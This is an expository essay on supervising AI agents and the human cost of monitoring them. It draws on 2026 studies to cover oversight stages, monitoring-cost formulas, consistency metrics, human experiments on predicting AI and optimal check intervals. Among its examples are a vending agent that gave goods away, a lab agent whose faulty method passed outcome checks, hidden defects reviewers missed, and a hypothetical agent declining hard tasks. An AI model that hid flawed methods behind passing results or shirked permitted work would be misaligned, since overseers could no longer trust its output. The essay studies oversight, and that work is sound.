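# Predictable AI agents and the cost of human monitoring

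## Supervising an AI agent and what it costs

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out which files to open, which commands to run and when the job is finished. People use agents to write software, analyse data, handle customer requests and draft documents. Agents also make mistakes, some of them expensive, so organisations usually make a person, the supervisor, responsible for noticing and correcting them. Because supervisors have limited attention, one proposal is to build agents whose behaviour people can predict, on the theory that such agents need less watching. Testing this proposal requires a clear account of what supervisors do and a way to measure how much effort their work takes.

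### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers for unusual drinks and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. The agent did some parts of the job well, which gave little warning that it would fail at others.

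AI agents are hard to supervise partly because of how they work. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary software: "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Foster breaks an agent into four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to some environment, and a generator that decides on courses of action while the agent is running. Engineers can inspect a fixed program before anyone runs it, but they can't inspect a course of action that the agent hasn't yet produced. Testing beforehand can therefore examine the generator, but not everything it will do.

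A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, including its tool calls and their results. The trajectory in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also includes the final work product, the material the agent retrieved, its intermediate files and any human interventions. Supervisors seldom read all of this. They see a trace, which is the part or summary of the trajectory that the software displays.

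Even a short task can produce a long trajectory. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two names, and the raw log was 7,230 words long.

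Meanwhile, each supervisor has more of this material to deal with. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is also working for longer stretches on its own.

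### How a person supervises an agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as every mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Passi and Singh divide this work by when it happens: steering before the agent runs, real-time monitoring while it runs, and post-hoc auditing after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes a similar division but separates planning with the agent from the limits a developer sets in advance.

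Supervision starts with setting the task and its limits. A developer may keep the agent out of certain directories, cap its spending, list things it must never delete, or maintain a file of standing instructions about the project. Some of the developers also split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. In a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw that sparse instructions left the agent to guess at the method, but full instructions could take so much effort to write that delegating the task was no longer worthwhile.

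The next opportunity to supervise is at approval. The supervisor can review the agent's plan before work begins, questioning, for example, why it includes two components where one would do. The supervisor can also require a permission prompt, a request for approval before the agent takes a particular action. Passi and Singh count such checkpoints as real-time monitoring. Their value depends heavily on timing. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that approval comes too late if the checkpoint is placed after the payment is made or the message is sent. Asking for approval of everything doesn't help either, because people who face constant prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this as approval fatigue.

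A supervisor can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, but the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it ran, and they noticed trouble from crude signs such as an unusually long run. The interviewers suspect this is because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. However, the interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company. Day-long requests have increased since then, so waiting for the result now looks harder to defend.

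The developers mostly discussed supervising agents by reviewing their work afterwards. They read through changed files, ran tests, or had another language model judge the output. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process, and a case from a biology laboratory shows that checking only the outcome can miss a faulty method. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the numbers fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they went back over the agent's steps.

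Most agents in use still run under close human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. Agents that run longer still need checking, but Shi and DiFranzo argue that the checking moves to the permissions someone sets beforehand, the records the system keeps, and the validation and repair that follow. They also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents for evidence of these arrangements. Traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6 and means of recovery in 2. Undisclosed controls may exist, but the public evidence suggests that a supervisor is much more likely to get a record to read than a well-timed opportunity to intervene.

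### Monitoring cost

Monitoring cost, as the term is used here, is the human attention spent per task on watching, approving and reviewing, for a given share of failures caught. For a batch of *N* tasks it comes to

monitoring cost per task = (*n* × *t* + *I* + *R*) / *N*

where *n* is the number of looks, *t* the average time per look, *I* the time lost to interruptions and *R* the time spent on repair. The two factors in the first term can move independently. A clearer trace shortens each look, while a good indication of which tasks need checking reduces the number of looks.

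Interruptions need their own term because they burden a person beyond the time spent answering. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who divides their attention among several agents. Each question carries one penalty for notifying the person and another for the time they take to respond, and a delay penalty is added for every period in which a task stays unfinished. An agent that finds the answer in old records can withdraw its question, but the notification has already interrupted the person. In this model, no rule that considers each agent separately gives the best order of questions, because every question delays the others. The burden of an agent's interruptions therefore depends partly on how many other agents the same person is supervising.

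The time it takes to correct an agent's mistakes is easy to underestimate. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after each correction they felt they had to review the whole output again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. If a review takes six minutes and a failure needs two rounds of correction, the supervisor reviews the output three times, for a total of 18 minutes. Some developers also found that once an agent had gone off course it did not recover, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started over.

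Supervising AI agents is probably expensive. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, from a software vendor's research institute and several universities, surveyed workers who estimated that AI saves them roughly 11 hours a week. The same workers spend more than six hours a week checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. These figures are the workers' own estimates for AI tools in general, so they give only a rough idea of the cost of supervising agents.

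The formula leaves out the time a supervisor spends giving instructions and setting limits. A comparison between two agents should keep that time the same for both. Otherwise, one agent could need less review only because its supervisor spent longer briefing it.

A comparison of monitoring costs should also hold fixed the share of failures that the supervisor catches, because a supervisor who never looks has a monitoring cost of zero. Economists faced the same problem in studying managers and employees. Jensen and Meckling (1976) count three costs of delegation: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the residual loss from decisions the principal would not have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to AI agents and observes that wider permission to act lowers monitoring costs but raises the residual loss.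 Reporting only the fall in monitoring costs therefore leaves out the rise in residual loss.

The time people spend checking an agent's work is a poor guide to how many failures they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect with no outward sign. Participants often felt highly confident while missing these defects, and many of their checks were too generic to expose them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies of a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is a saving by the definition above, at least within a single check, but it could become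 a loss if the extra confidence led people to check fewer tasks.

Even when the share of failures is equal, the failures may differ in severity. Ten formatting errors matter less than one deleted database. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this in their method of choosing an oversight policy. An organisation sets the reliability it needs from the agent and the human reviewers together, can add a limit on the severity of losses, and looks for the cheapest policy that meets these requirements.

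### Two agents that fail equally often

Three properties could make an agent easier to predict. Consistency is how similar an agent's results and steps are when it repeats the same task. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Legibility is how quickly and correctly a person can tell from an agent's behaviour or trace what it is doing and whether it is right. "Predictability" here covers all three, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for the quality of an agent's confidence.

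None of the three is the same as accuracy. As Rabanser and colleagues note, an accuracy score does not distinguish an agent that fails on particular, foreseeable tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Suppose two agents each fail 10 tasks in 100, and a 6-minute review finds any failure. If the first agent fails at random, its supervisor has to review about 80 tasks to catch 8 of the 10 failures, which takes 480 minutes. The second agent flags 20 tasks in advance as doubtful, including 8 that it goes on to fail. Its supervisor reviews those 20 and catches the same number of failures in 120 minutes. Monitoring therefore takes 1.2 minutes per task instead of 4.8. If each failure takes equally long to fix, repair time is the same for both agents, since each supervisor has eight failures to fix.

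How much the supervisor saves depends on how many failures they are willing to miss. Two of the second agent's failures are among the 80 tasks it did not flag, and finding each one takes about 40 more reviews on average.

| Failures to catch, out of 10 | Failures at random | Eight failures among 20 flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 reviews, 480 minutes | 20 reviews, 120 minutes |
| 9 | 90 reviews, 540 minutes | 60 reviews, 360 minutes |
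| All 10 | 100 reviews, 600 minutes | 100 reviews, 600 minutes |

The flags save three quarters of the supervisor's time if catching eight failures is enough, and a third if the supervisor needs to catch nine. They save no time if the supervisor must be sure of catching every failure.

The reviewer's accuracy matters as much. If reviewers miss one failure in five, they will catch between six and seven failures in the 20 flagged tasks. To catch eight, they would have to review all 100 tasks for either agent, so neither agent would have an advantage at that target.

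Real agents do differ in this way, though less dramatically. Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two of the systems had nearly equal accuracy when they worked alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To raise accuracy to 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of the more accurate system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's.

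### The argument for predictable agents

The case for saving attention through predictability rests on four premises:

1. Developers can make agents more predictable.
2. A supervisor who can predict an agent looks less often or more briefly.
3. The attention saved was not needed to catch failures.
4. The saving exceeds any loss of capability.

The first premise is a claim about engineering, and progress in other areas does not guarantee that it holds. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which they define to include consistency and the quality of confidence. Anyone who wants a predictable agent probably has to work on predictability directly.

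Premise 2 concerns how people behave. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists predictability among the conditions for effective oversight, along with awareness of the situation, time to intervene and a manageable workload, but it does not show that predictability reduces workload. In the clinical audits, an optimised rule determined the share of cases sent to a clinician, so they do not show how much people would choose to review. A person left to decide may keep checking everything out of caution, or stop checking for reasons unrelated to the agent's record.

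In the example of the two agents, premise 3 holds because the example assumes that the flags are good and that the reviewer finds every failure in the tasks they open. Outside the example, a supervisor who looks less may miss a kind of failure that nobody expected. Passi and Singh argue that supervising a mostly reliable agent can be more difficult than supervising one that often fails, because its successes lead people to monitor it too little. If they are right, a change that satisfies premise 2 could undermine premise 3.

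The fourth premise limits how much work the agent can give up to become predictable. The flags in the example save 360 minutes per 100 tasks. If the agent became predictable by declining difficult tasks, and a person needed an hour to do each one, six declined tasks per 100 would cancel that saving.

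## Consistent behaviour and what people can predict from it

Consistency is the simplest of the three properties to measure. A tester gives an agent the same task several times and compares the runs. Supervisors, however, usually assign new tasks and have to judge from earlier ones whether the agent will manage them. They may be unable to predict this even if the agent behaves consistently whenever it repeats a task.

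### Consistent outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues ask whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it takes the same steps, and whether it uses the same amount of time and money. For results, they start from *p*, the agent's success rate over repeated runs of one task, and average over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

The formula is a rescaled variance. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if the agent solves it exactly half the time. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten scores only 0.64. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent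 approves a refund in three runs and denies the identical request in two, so it scores 0.04.

Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so *p* is either 1 or 0 for each task and its score is 1. The second has a 50% chance on every attempt at any task, so its score is 0. If someone picks a task at random and asks for it five times, the first agent gets all five right with probability 0.5, the chance of drawing a task it can do. The second agent gets all five right with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

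| Agent | Outcome consistency | Chance of solving a random task five times running | Chance of solving it at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 50% of tasks | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 0.36 | 0.33 | over 0.99 |
| Fails every task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

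The inconsistent agent is better for work where a test can recognise a right answer without human review, such as a program that must pass a complete set of automated checks. As the last column shows, five attempts by this agent will solve 97% of the tasks, while retrying the consistent agent achieves nothing. When a person has to judge each attempt, the consistent agent is better because every retry requires another review. Consistency is therefore most valuable where checking takes a lot of human time, which is also where monitoring is a problem.

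Rabanser and colleagues argue that when an agent fails on the same tasks in every run, developers can also debug those failures one by one and put safeguards around those tasks. If the agent fails on different tasks each time, developers can't tell which tasks need safeguards.

### Consistent steps and costs

A supervisor who reads traces also benefits if the traces are similar to one another. Rabanser and colleagues measure this similarity in two ways. They compare how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also compare the order of the actions, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. They average each distance over all pairs of runs and subtract the result from 1.

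Suppose a coding agent has to add a check to a login form. In one run it reads the code, edits it and then tests it. In the next it writes a test first, then reads, then edits. If the test counts as the same type of action in both runs, the frequencies are identical and the first measure is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, removing the test from the end and inserting it at the start, so the distance is two thirds and the second measure is about 0.33. Both runs may produce equally good code, but a reviewer who has learned where to look in the first trace has to work that out again for the second. Rabanser and colleagues note that a varying order makes it harder to review code and undo changes.

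The paper measures consistency in resource use from successful runs only. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to outside services, it divides the standard deviation of the amount used by the mean. It then averages these ratios and converts the average into a score with a negative exponential. A standard deviation half as large as the mean gives a score of 0.61, and one equal to the mean gives 0.37. The paper's example is a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request.

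Swings of that size are mainly a budgeting problem, but they also affect supervision. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an unusually long run is a warning sign, but this sign is useful only if ordinary runs take similar amounts of time. If an agent's successful runs vary fifty-fold, a long run is weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The agent talks with a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the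 other 26. Each model attempted every task five times.

The team also tried to remove deliberate randomness. Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how freely they depart from the most likely next word, and the team set it to zero where possible. The runs still differed. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the arithmetic, which can change with the number of other requests a server is handling. People who raise the temperature to get better answers may see less consistency than the team measured.

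Outcome consistency was low for every model on both benchmarks, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent. If anything, the scores slightly overstate consistency. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

The agents' steps were more consistent than their results in one respect. Across runs of the same task, agents chose similar types of action but performed them in different orders. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning. Spending varied widely, especially on GAIA, and for most models it varied more on harder questions. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on those questions than on easy ones. Consistency was generally higher on τ-bench, probably because a customer-service agent, unlike a web researcher, has a limited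 set of actions to choose from. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

Identical reruns are also an easier test than ordinary use, because people word the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on five rewordings of each task, all with the same meaning. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, several lost a good deal, perhaps because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and compound the misunderstanding. A supervisor therefore has some reason to worry when a task that an agent has done successfully is worded differently.

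These results cover two benchmarks, each tested with one scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The team has not yet tested commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which have more elaborate scaffolds and could well be more consistent.

### Consistent failure and varied routes

An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. This isn't a defect in the formula, because a supervisor would soon stop giving such an agent work, and it would then take up none of their attention. But a consistency score is uninformative without the accuracy beside it. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time. A developer could truthfully report that as an improvement in consistency, but few users would want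 it.

A supervisor who doubts an answer can run the agent again and compare, but this check, one of the easiest, doesn't catch consistent failure either. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but an agent that repeats the same wrong answer will pass. The outcome measure gives this agent the same score of 1 as an agent that gives five different wrong answers, because it records only success or failure. A supervisor can detect the varied errors with a second run, but detecting the repeated error requires someone to know the right answer or examine the method.

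Reliability engineers include correctness in their definition of reliability, so an agent that always fails is unreliable even though it is consistent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a system performs correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, over repeated demands. Pan, Hong and Xie count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. They count an agent as reliable when it recognises that it lacks the information to finish and hands the task to a person. They add that evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration tested, so after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool, someone has to retest whatever the change affects.

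An agent that reaches the same correct result by different routes is a harder case, because its outcome consistency is 1 but its step consistency may be low. If the supervisor checks only results, and the check is sound, the variation does no harm. It may even help, since an agent that knows several ways to do a job can try another when one is blocked. In brainstorming, variety is the goal. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving step consistency out of the overall score where flexibility matters.

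The variation adds a lot of monitoring work when an unsound method can still produce a sound result, as in the fruit-fly laboratory. If that agent had used the same method every time, one careful review would have covered all its runs, but if it had sometimes averaged over the group and sometimes picked one fly, the researchers would have had to check the method on each run. Consistency therefore reduces monitoring mainly in work where someone has to approve the method as well as the result. A consistent but faulty method also reduces monitoring until someone finds the fault, but by then it affects every run.

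### Predicting a player that behaves unlike a person

Even when an agent behaves consistently, people may not be able to predict the result. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this with a video game in which the player has to land a spaceship between two flags on the moon. The 119 student participants first played 30 rounds themselves, and most never landed successfully. They then watched 20 recorded landing attempts by an AI player and 20 by a human expert. Each recording stopped between halfway and three quarters of the way through, and the participants guessed whether the ship would land safely. They received money for correct guesses but no feedback between guesses.

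The AI player was a neural network that had learned by playing many games. It tended to come down outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the middle, whereas people usually tried to steady the ship above the landing pad and lower it from there. The researchers chose recordings in which both players succeeded equally often, so neither was easier to predict merely because it was better at the game.

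| Share of guesses that were correct | AI player | Human player |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, participants told who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, participants told who was flying | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, participants not told | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, participants not told | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Participants predicted the human player better than the AI player in every condition, by about nine percentage points overall. Telling them who was flying made no significant difference, so the AI player was apparently harder to predict because of how it flew rather than because of prejudice about machines.

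Kandul and colleagues point out that all these results beat a coin toss, but always answering "success" is a higher baseline, because 60% of the recorded landings were successful. Participants were right about the AI player roughly 59% of the time, so seeing half or more of each landing gave them effectively no advantage over that constant guess. They did better with the human player, at 66% to 68%.

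They also didn't notice the gap. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave similar figures for both players. Participants who had landed more often in practice were no better at predicting either player, but they were more confident in their predictions, by about 2 points for each additional 10 percentage points of successful landings. This casts doubt on the common idea that an expert in a task will know when to distrust an AI system doing it.

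The experiment is a limited guide to supervising agents. Participants had only a spaceship's movements to go on, whereas an agent built on a language model also leaves a record in ordinary words. They had little time to get used to the AI player, and without feedback they couldn't learn from their mistakes. A supervisor who works with the same agent for months is in a better position, provided they find out when the agent has failed.

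### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied people who did get feedback. The study focused on the error boundary, the line between the cases a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. A person who knows where this line runs can accept the system's answers where it is right and take over where it is wrong. If they have the wrong line in mind, they accept bad answers, waste time redoing good ones, or both.

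In their experiment, workers recruited online worked on a simulated assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours went past, and an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. At these rates, accepting pays only when Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so knowledge of manufacturing didn't help, and workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

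The workers did learn when the rule was clean and they had enough rounds. In one worker's record, Marvin failed whenever an object was both small and a circle. The worker first concluded that small red circles were the problem and kept accepting Marvin's judgements about small blue ones. After losing money on those, the worker avoided small blue circles but then made a mistake on a red one, and only then combined the two lessons. Most of the worker's mistakes came before about round 45. A supervisor who checked five of an agent's tasks a day would need nine working days to see that many cases, and this rule had only two conditions, with objects that had three visible features.

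Workers earned less when Marvin failed on objects fitting either of two descriptions, such as red squares and small circles, than when a single description covered all its failures. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible explanations for each failure. With the number of features held constant, however, adding conditions to a single description helped. Bansal and colleagues explain that each added condition made the failures more specific. A rule that takes longer to state can therefore be easier to work with if it rarely applies.

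The comparison most relevant to consistency tested boundaries that were partly random. In the first version, Marvin always failed on objects that fitted the description and never on others. In two further versions, it failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, and still never on the rest. Workers found these harder, but the share of workers making the best choice rose steadily with practice towards 100%. In the last version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to 50% and hardly improved.

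Some of this may be due to the payments. With the clean rule, a worker who understood it earned 4 cents for every object they safely accepted. With failures on both sides, a worker with the same understanding earned only about 1 cent per accepted object on average, since 15% of acceptances cost 16 cents. Workers might have understood the rule but seen little point in acting on it. But a supervisor would also have little reason to stop checking a safe category that occasionally contains a serious failure.

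The results probably also make people look like better learners than they are. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried and failed to find the rule. Marvin also isn't much like an agent, since it gave a single yes-or-no judgement on objects with a few visible features. But there is little other evidence. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

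Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a boundary may look random to the person using a system. The model may have given up accuracy on some cases near the boundary to generalise better, the outcome may be partly random, or the system and the person may see different information. The third reason shows most clearly how consistency differs from predictability. An agent that fails whenever a certain file is too long for it to read in full would fail on the same tasks every time and score 1 for consistency. But a supervisor who sees only the task descriptions would find the failures scattered among tasks that look alike. Repeated runs would confirm that the agent is consistent but would not help the supervisor predict its failures.

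People supervising agents may also lack feedback on errors. Marvin's errors immediately cost the worker money, but participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues got no such signal when they missed a defect. A supervisor without this feedback is closer to the students watching the spaceships, because nothing corrects the supervisor's impression of where the agent succeeds.

### A boundary that is hard to learn

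OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance is still uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both are routine technical jobs at an AI company, so an outsider would have little reason to expect one success rate to be three times the other.

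The length of a task is a much weaker guide to whether the agents will complete it. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A supervisor who sorted work by length would be separating tasks with fairly similar chances of success.

This boundary is simple in one sense, because people can see the type of work in advance. But the agents fail on both sides of it, on 21% of the monitoring tasks and 75% of the coding tasks. That division is less sharp than the 15% and 85% that Marvin's users were unable to learn. In that game, accepting an answer becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 80%, and the agents' 79% on monitoring tasks would fall just short.

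Supervisors needn't discover such a boundary by trial and error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system and then tell its users how it performs on particular groups of cases. OpenAI's failure rates by type of work are close to being a description of this kind, and a rough calculation suggests how many reviews one might save. Suppose an agent does 100 coding tasks and 100 monitoring tasks and fails at these rates, for 96 failures in all, and that reviewing a failed task always reveals the failure. A supervisor who reviews all the coding tasks and none of the monitoring tasks catches 75 failures, or 78%, in 100 reviews. Catching the same share by reviewing at random would take about 156 reviews, so the description saves over a third of the work. To catch 90% of the failures, the supervisor would also have to review about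 half the monitoring tasks, and the saving would shrink to around 15%.

The description also goes out of date. In March, the agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones, so both rates at least doubled in seven months. A supervisor who worked out in the spring which tasks to keep from the agent would by the autumn have been withholding some that it could do.

The success rate for a whole category doesn't show how consistent the agents are within it. A rate of 79% could mean that the agents always succeed at the same 79% of monitoring tasks, which gives an outcome consistency of 1. It could also mean that they have a 79% chance of succeeding at each task, which gives an outcome consistency of about 0.34. Running the same tasks repeatedly would distinguish the two. If the same tasks failed each time, someone could look for what they had in common and use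 it to divide the category more finely. If different tasks failed each time, no such division would be possible, and people would need another signal, such as the agent's own confidence in each result, to choose which monitoring tasks to review.

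## How often a supervisor needs to look

Under premise 2, a supervisor who can predict an agent looks at it less often or more briefly. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how often people need to look at machines, first cockpit instruments and later robots. Their models give a rough idea of how much attention predictability could save, but they describe an ideal supervisor, and real ones may behave differently.

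### Watching several dials

Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, pointed out that an operator can look at only one place at a time and so has to read multiple instruments in turn. Earlier researchers had filmed pilots' eyes during landings and concluded that pilots look most often at the most important instruments. Senders wanted to calculate in advance how often an operator would need to look at each instrument.

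*On Senders’s Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes the experiments that followed. Participants watched a bank of dials and pressed a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. Each pointer seemed to move at random, but Senders had fixed its bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement. Pointers with a higher bandwidth swung back and forth faster.

According to signal theory, an observer who wants to reconstruct a signal completely from separate readings has to take them at more than twice the signal's bandwidth. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 cycles per second therefore needs about one look per second. In an experiment with four dials, five participants looked at each dial at a rate of about 2.44 times its bandwidth, and the correlation between a dial's bandwidth and how often they looked at it was 0.98.

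The share of a person's attention that a dial takes up is the number of looks it needs per second multiplied by the length of each look in seconds. Suppose four dials have bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second, and each look lasts 0.3 seconds. Together they take up 72% of the person's time. A fifth dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 would need another 29%, slightly more than the 28% left.

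A supervisor also has reason to vary the interval between looks. In Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, the time until the next look depends on the last reading. Senders later compared this to reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. The reader should look up sooner if the infant was near the edge or heading towards it at the last look, or if the infant is generally active. Similarly, a supervisor should check sooner on an agent that has spent most of its budget than on one that has only opened some files.

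Bandwidth doesn't account for how much a missed event matters. Wickens and colleagues later built the SEEV model, in which salience, effort, expectancy and value direct attention. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, which applies the model to anaesthesia, defines these factors for a person supervising equipment. Salience is how strongly something attracts the eye, and effort is the work of getting to the information, such as turning one's head. Expectancy is how often the person expects something new there, which comes directly from Senders's bandwidth. Value is how much the information matters to the main goal. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek found a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and how pilots divided their attention across a realistic 747 cockpit.

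Predictability gives a supervisor less reason to look at an agent because it lowers expectancy, the supervisor's expectation of seeing something new. But the value of looking remains high if the agent can, for example, delete a database.

People also seem to depend on salience more than Senders assumed. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) had 33 students watch six dials, and in half the trials the screen showed only the dial they were looking at. Without peripheral vision, the students distributed their attention much less effectively, so in the ordinary trials they were probably noticing fast pointers out of the corner of their eye. A supervisor whose agents run on a remote server has no such cue unless the software raises an alert, and so has to rely on expectation, which served the students poorly. But the students had only seven one-minute trials in each condition,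 while Senders's participants practised for an hour a day over 30 days.

### The best interval between looks

Suppose that an agent works continuously, gives no sign when it fails, and keeps doing damage until someone looks. Each look costs *c*, failures arrive at rate *r*, an unnoticed failure costs *L* per hour, and the supervisor looks once every *T* hours. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two looks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2. The total cost is

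cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rLT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*))

Reliability engineers use models with the same trade-off to schedule inspections of railway tracks, drains and factories, as Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Users Check?*

If a look takes 2 minutes, the agent fails once in 10 hours, and each hour of unnoticed failure creates 60 minutes of repair work, the best interval between looks is √(4/6) hours, or about 49 minutes. The supervisor then spends about 2.4 minutes per hour looking and the same amount on repairs.

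Because of the square root, the supervisor's effort falls more slowly than the number of failures. If the agent fails a quarter as often, the best interval doubles to 98 minutes and the total cost halves. The square root also limits the effect of errors in estimating *r*. A supervisor who overestimates the failure rate by a factor of four will look twice as often as they should, and one who underestimates it by the same factor will look half as often. Either error raises the total cost by only 25%.

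The formula assumes that a supervisor who looks will always spot a failure. If the chance of spotting one is only 80% per look, failures last longer and the best interval shrinks from 49 minutes to 40.

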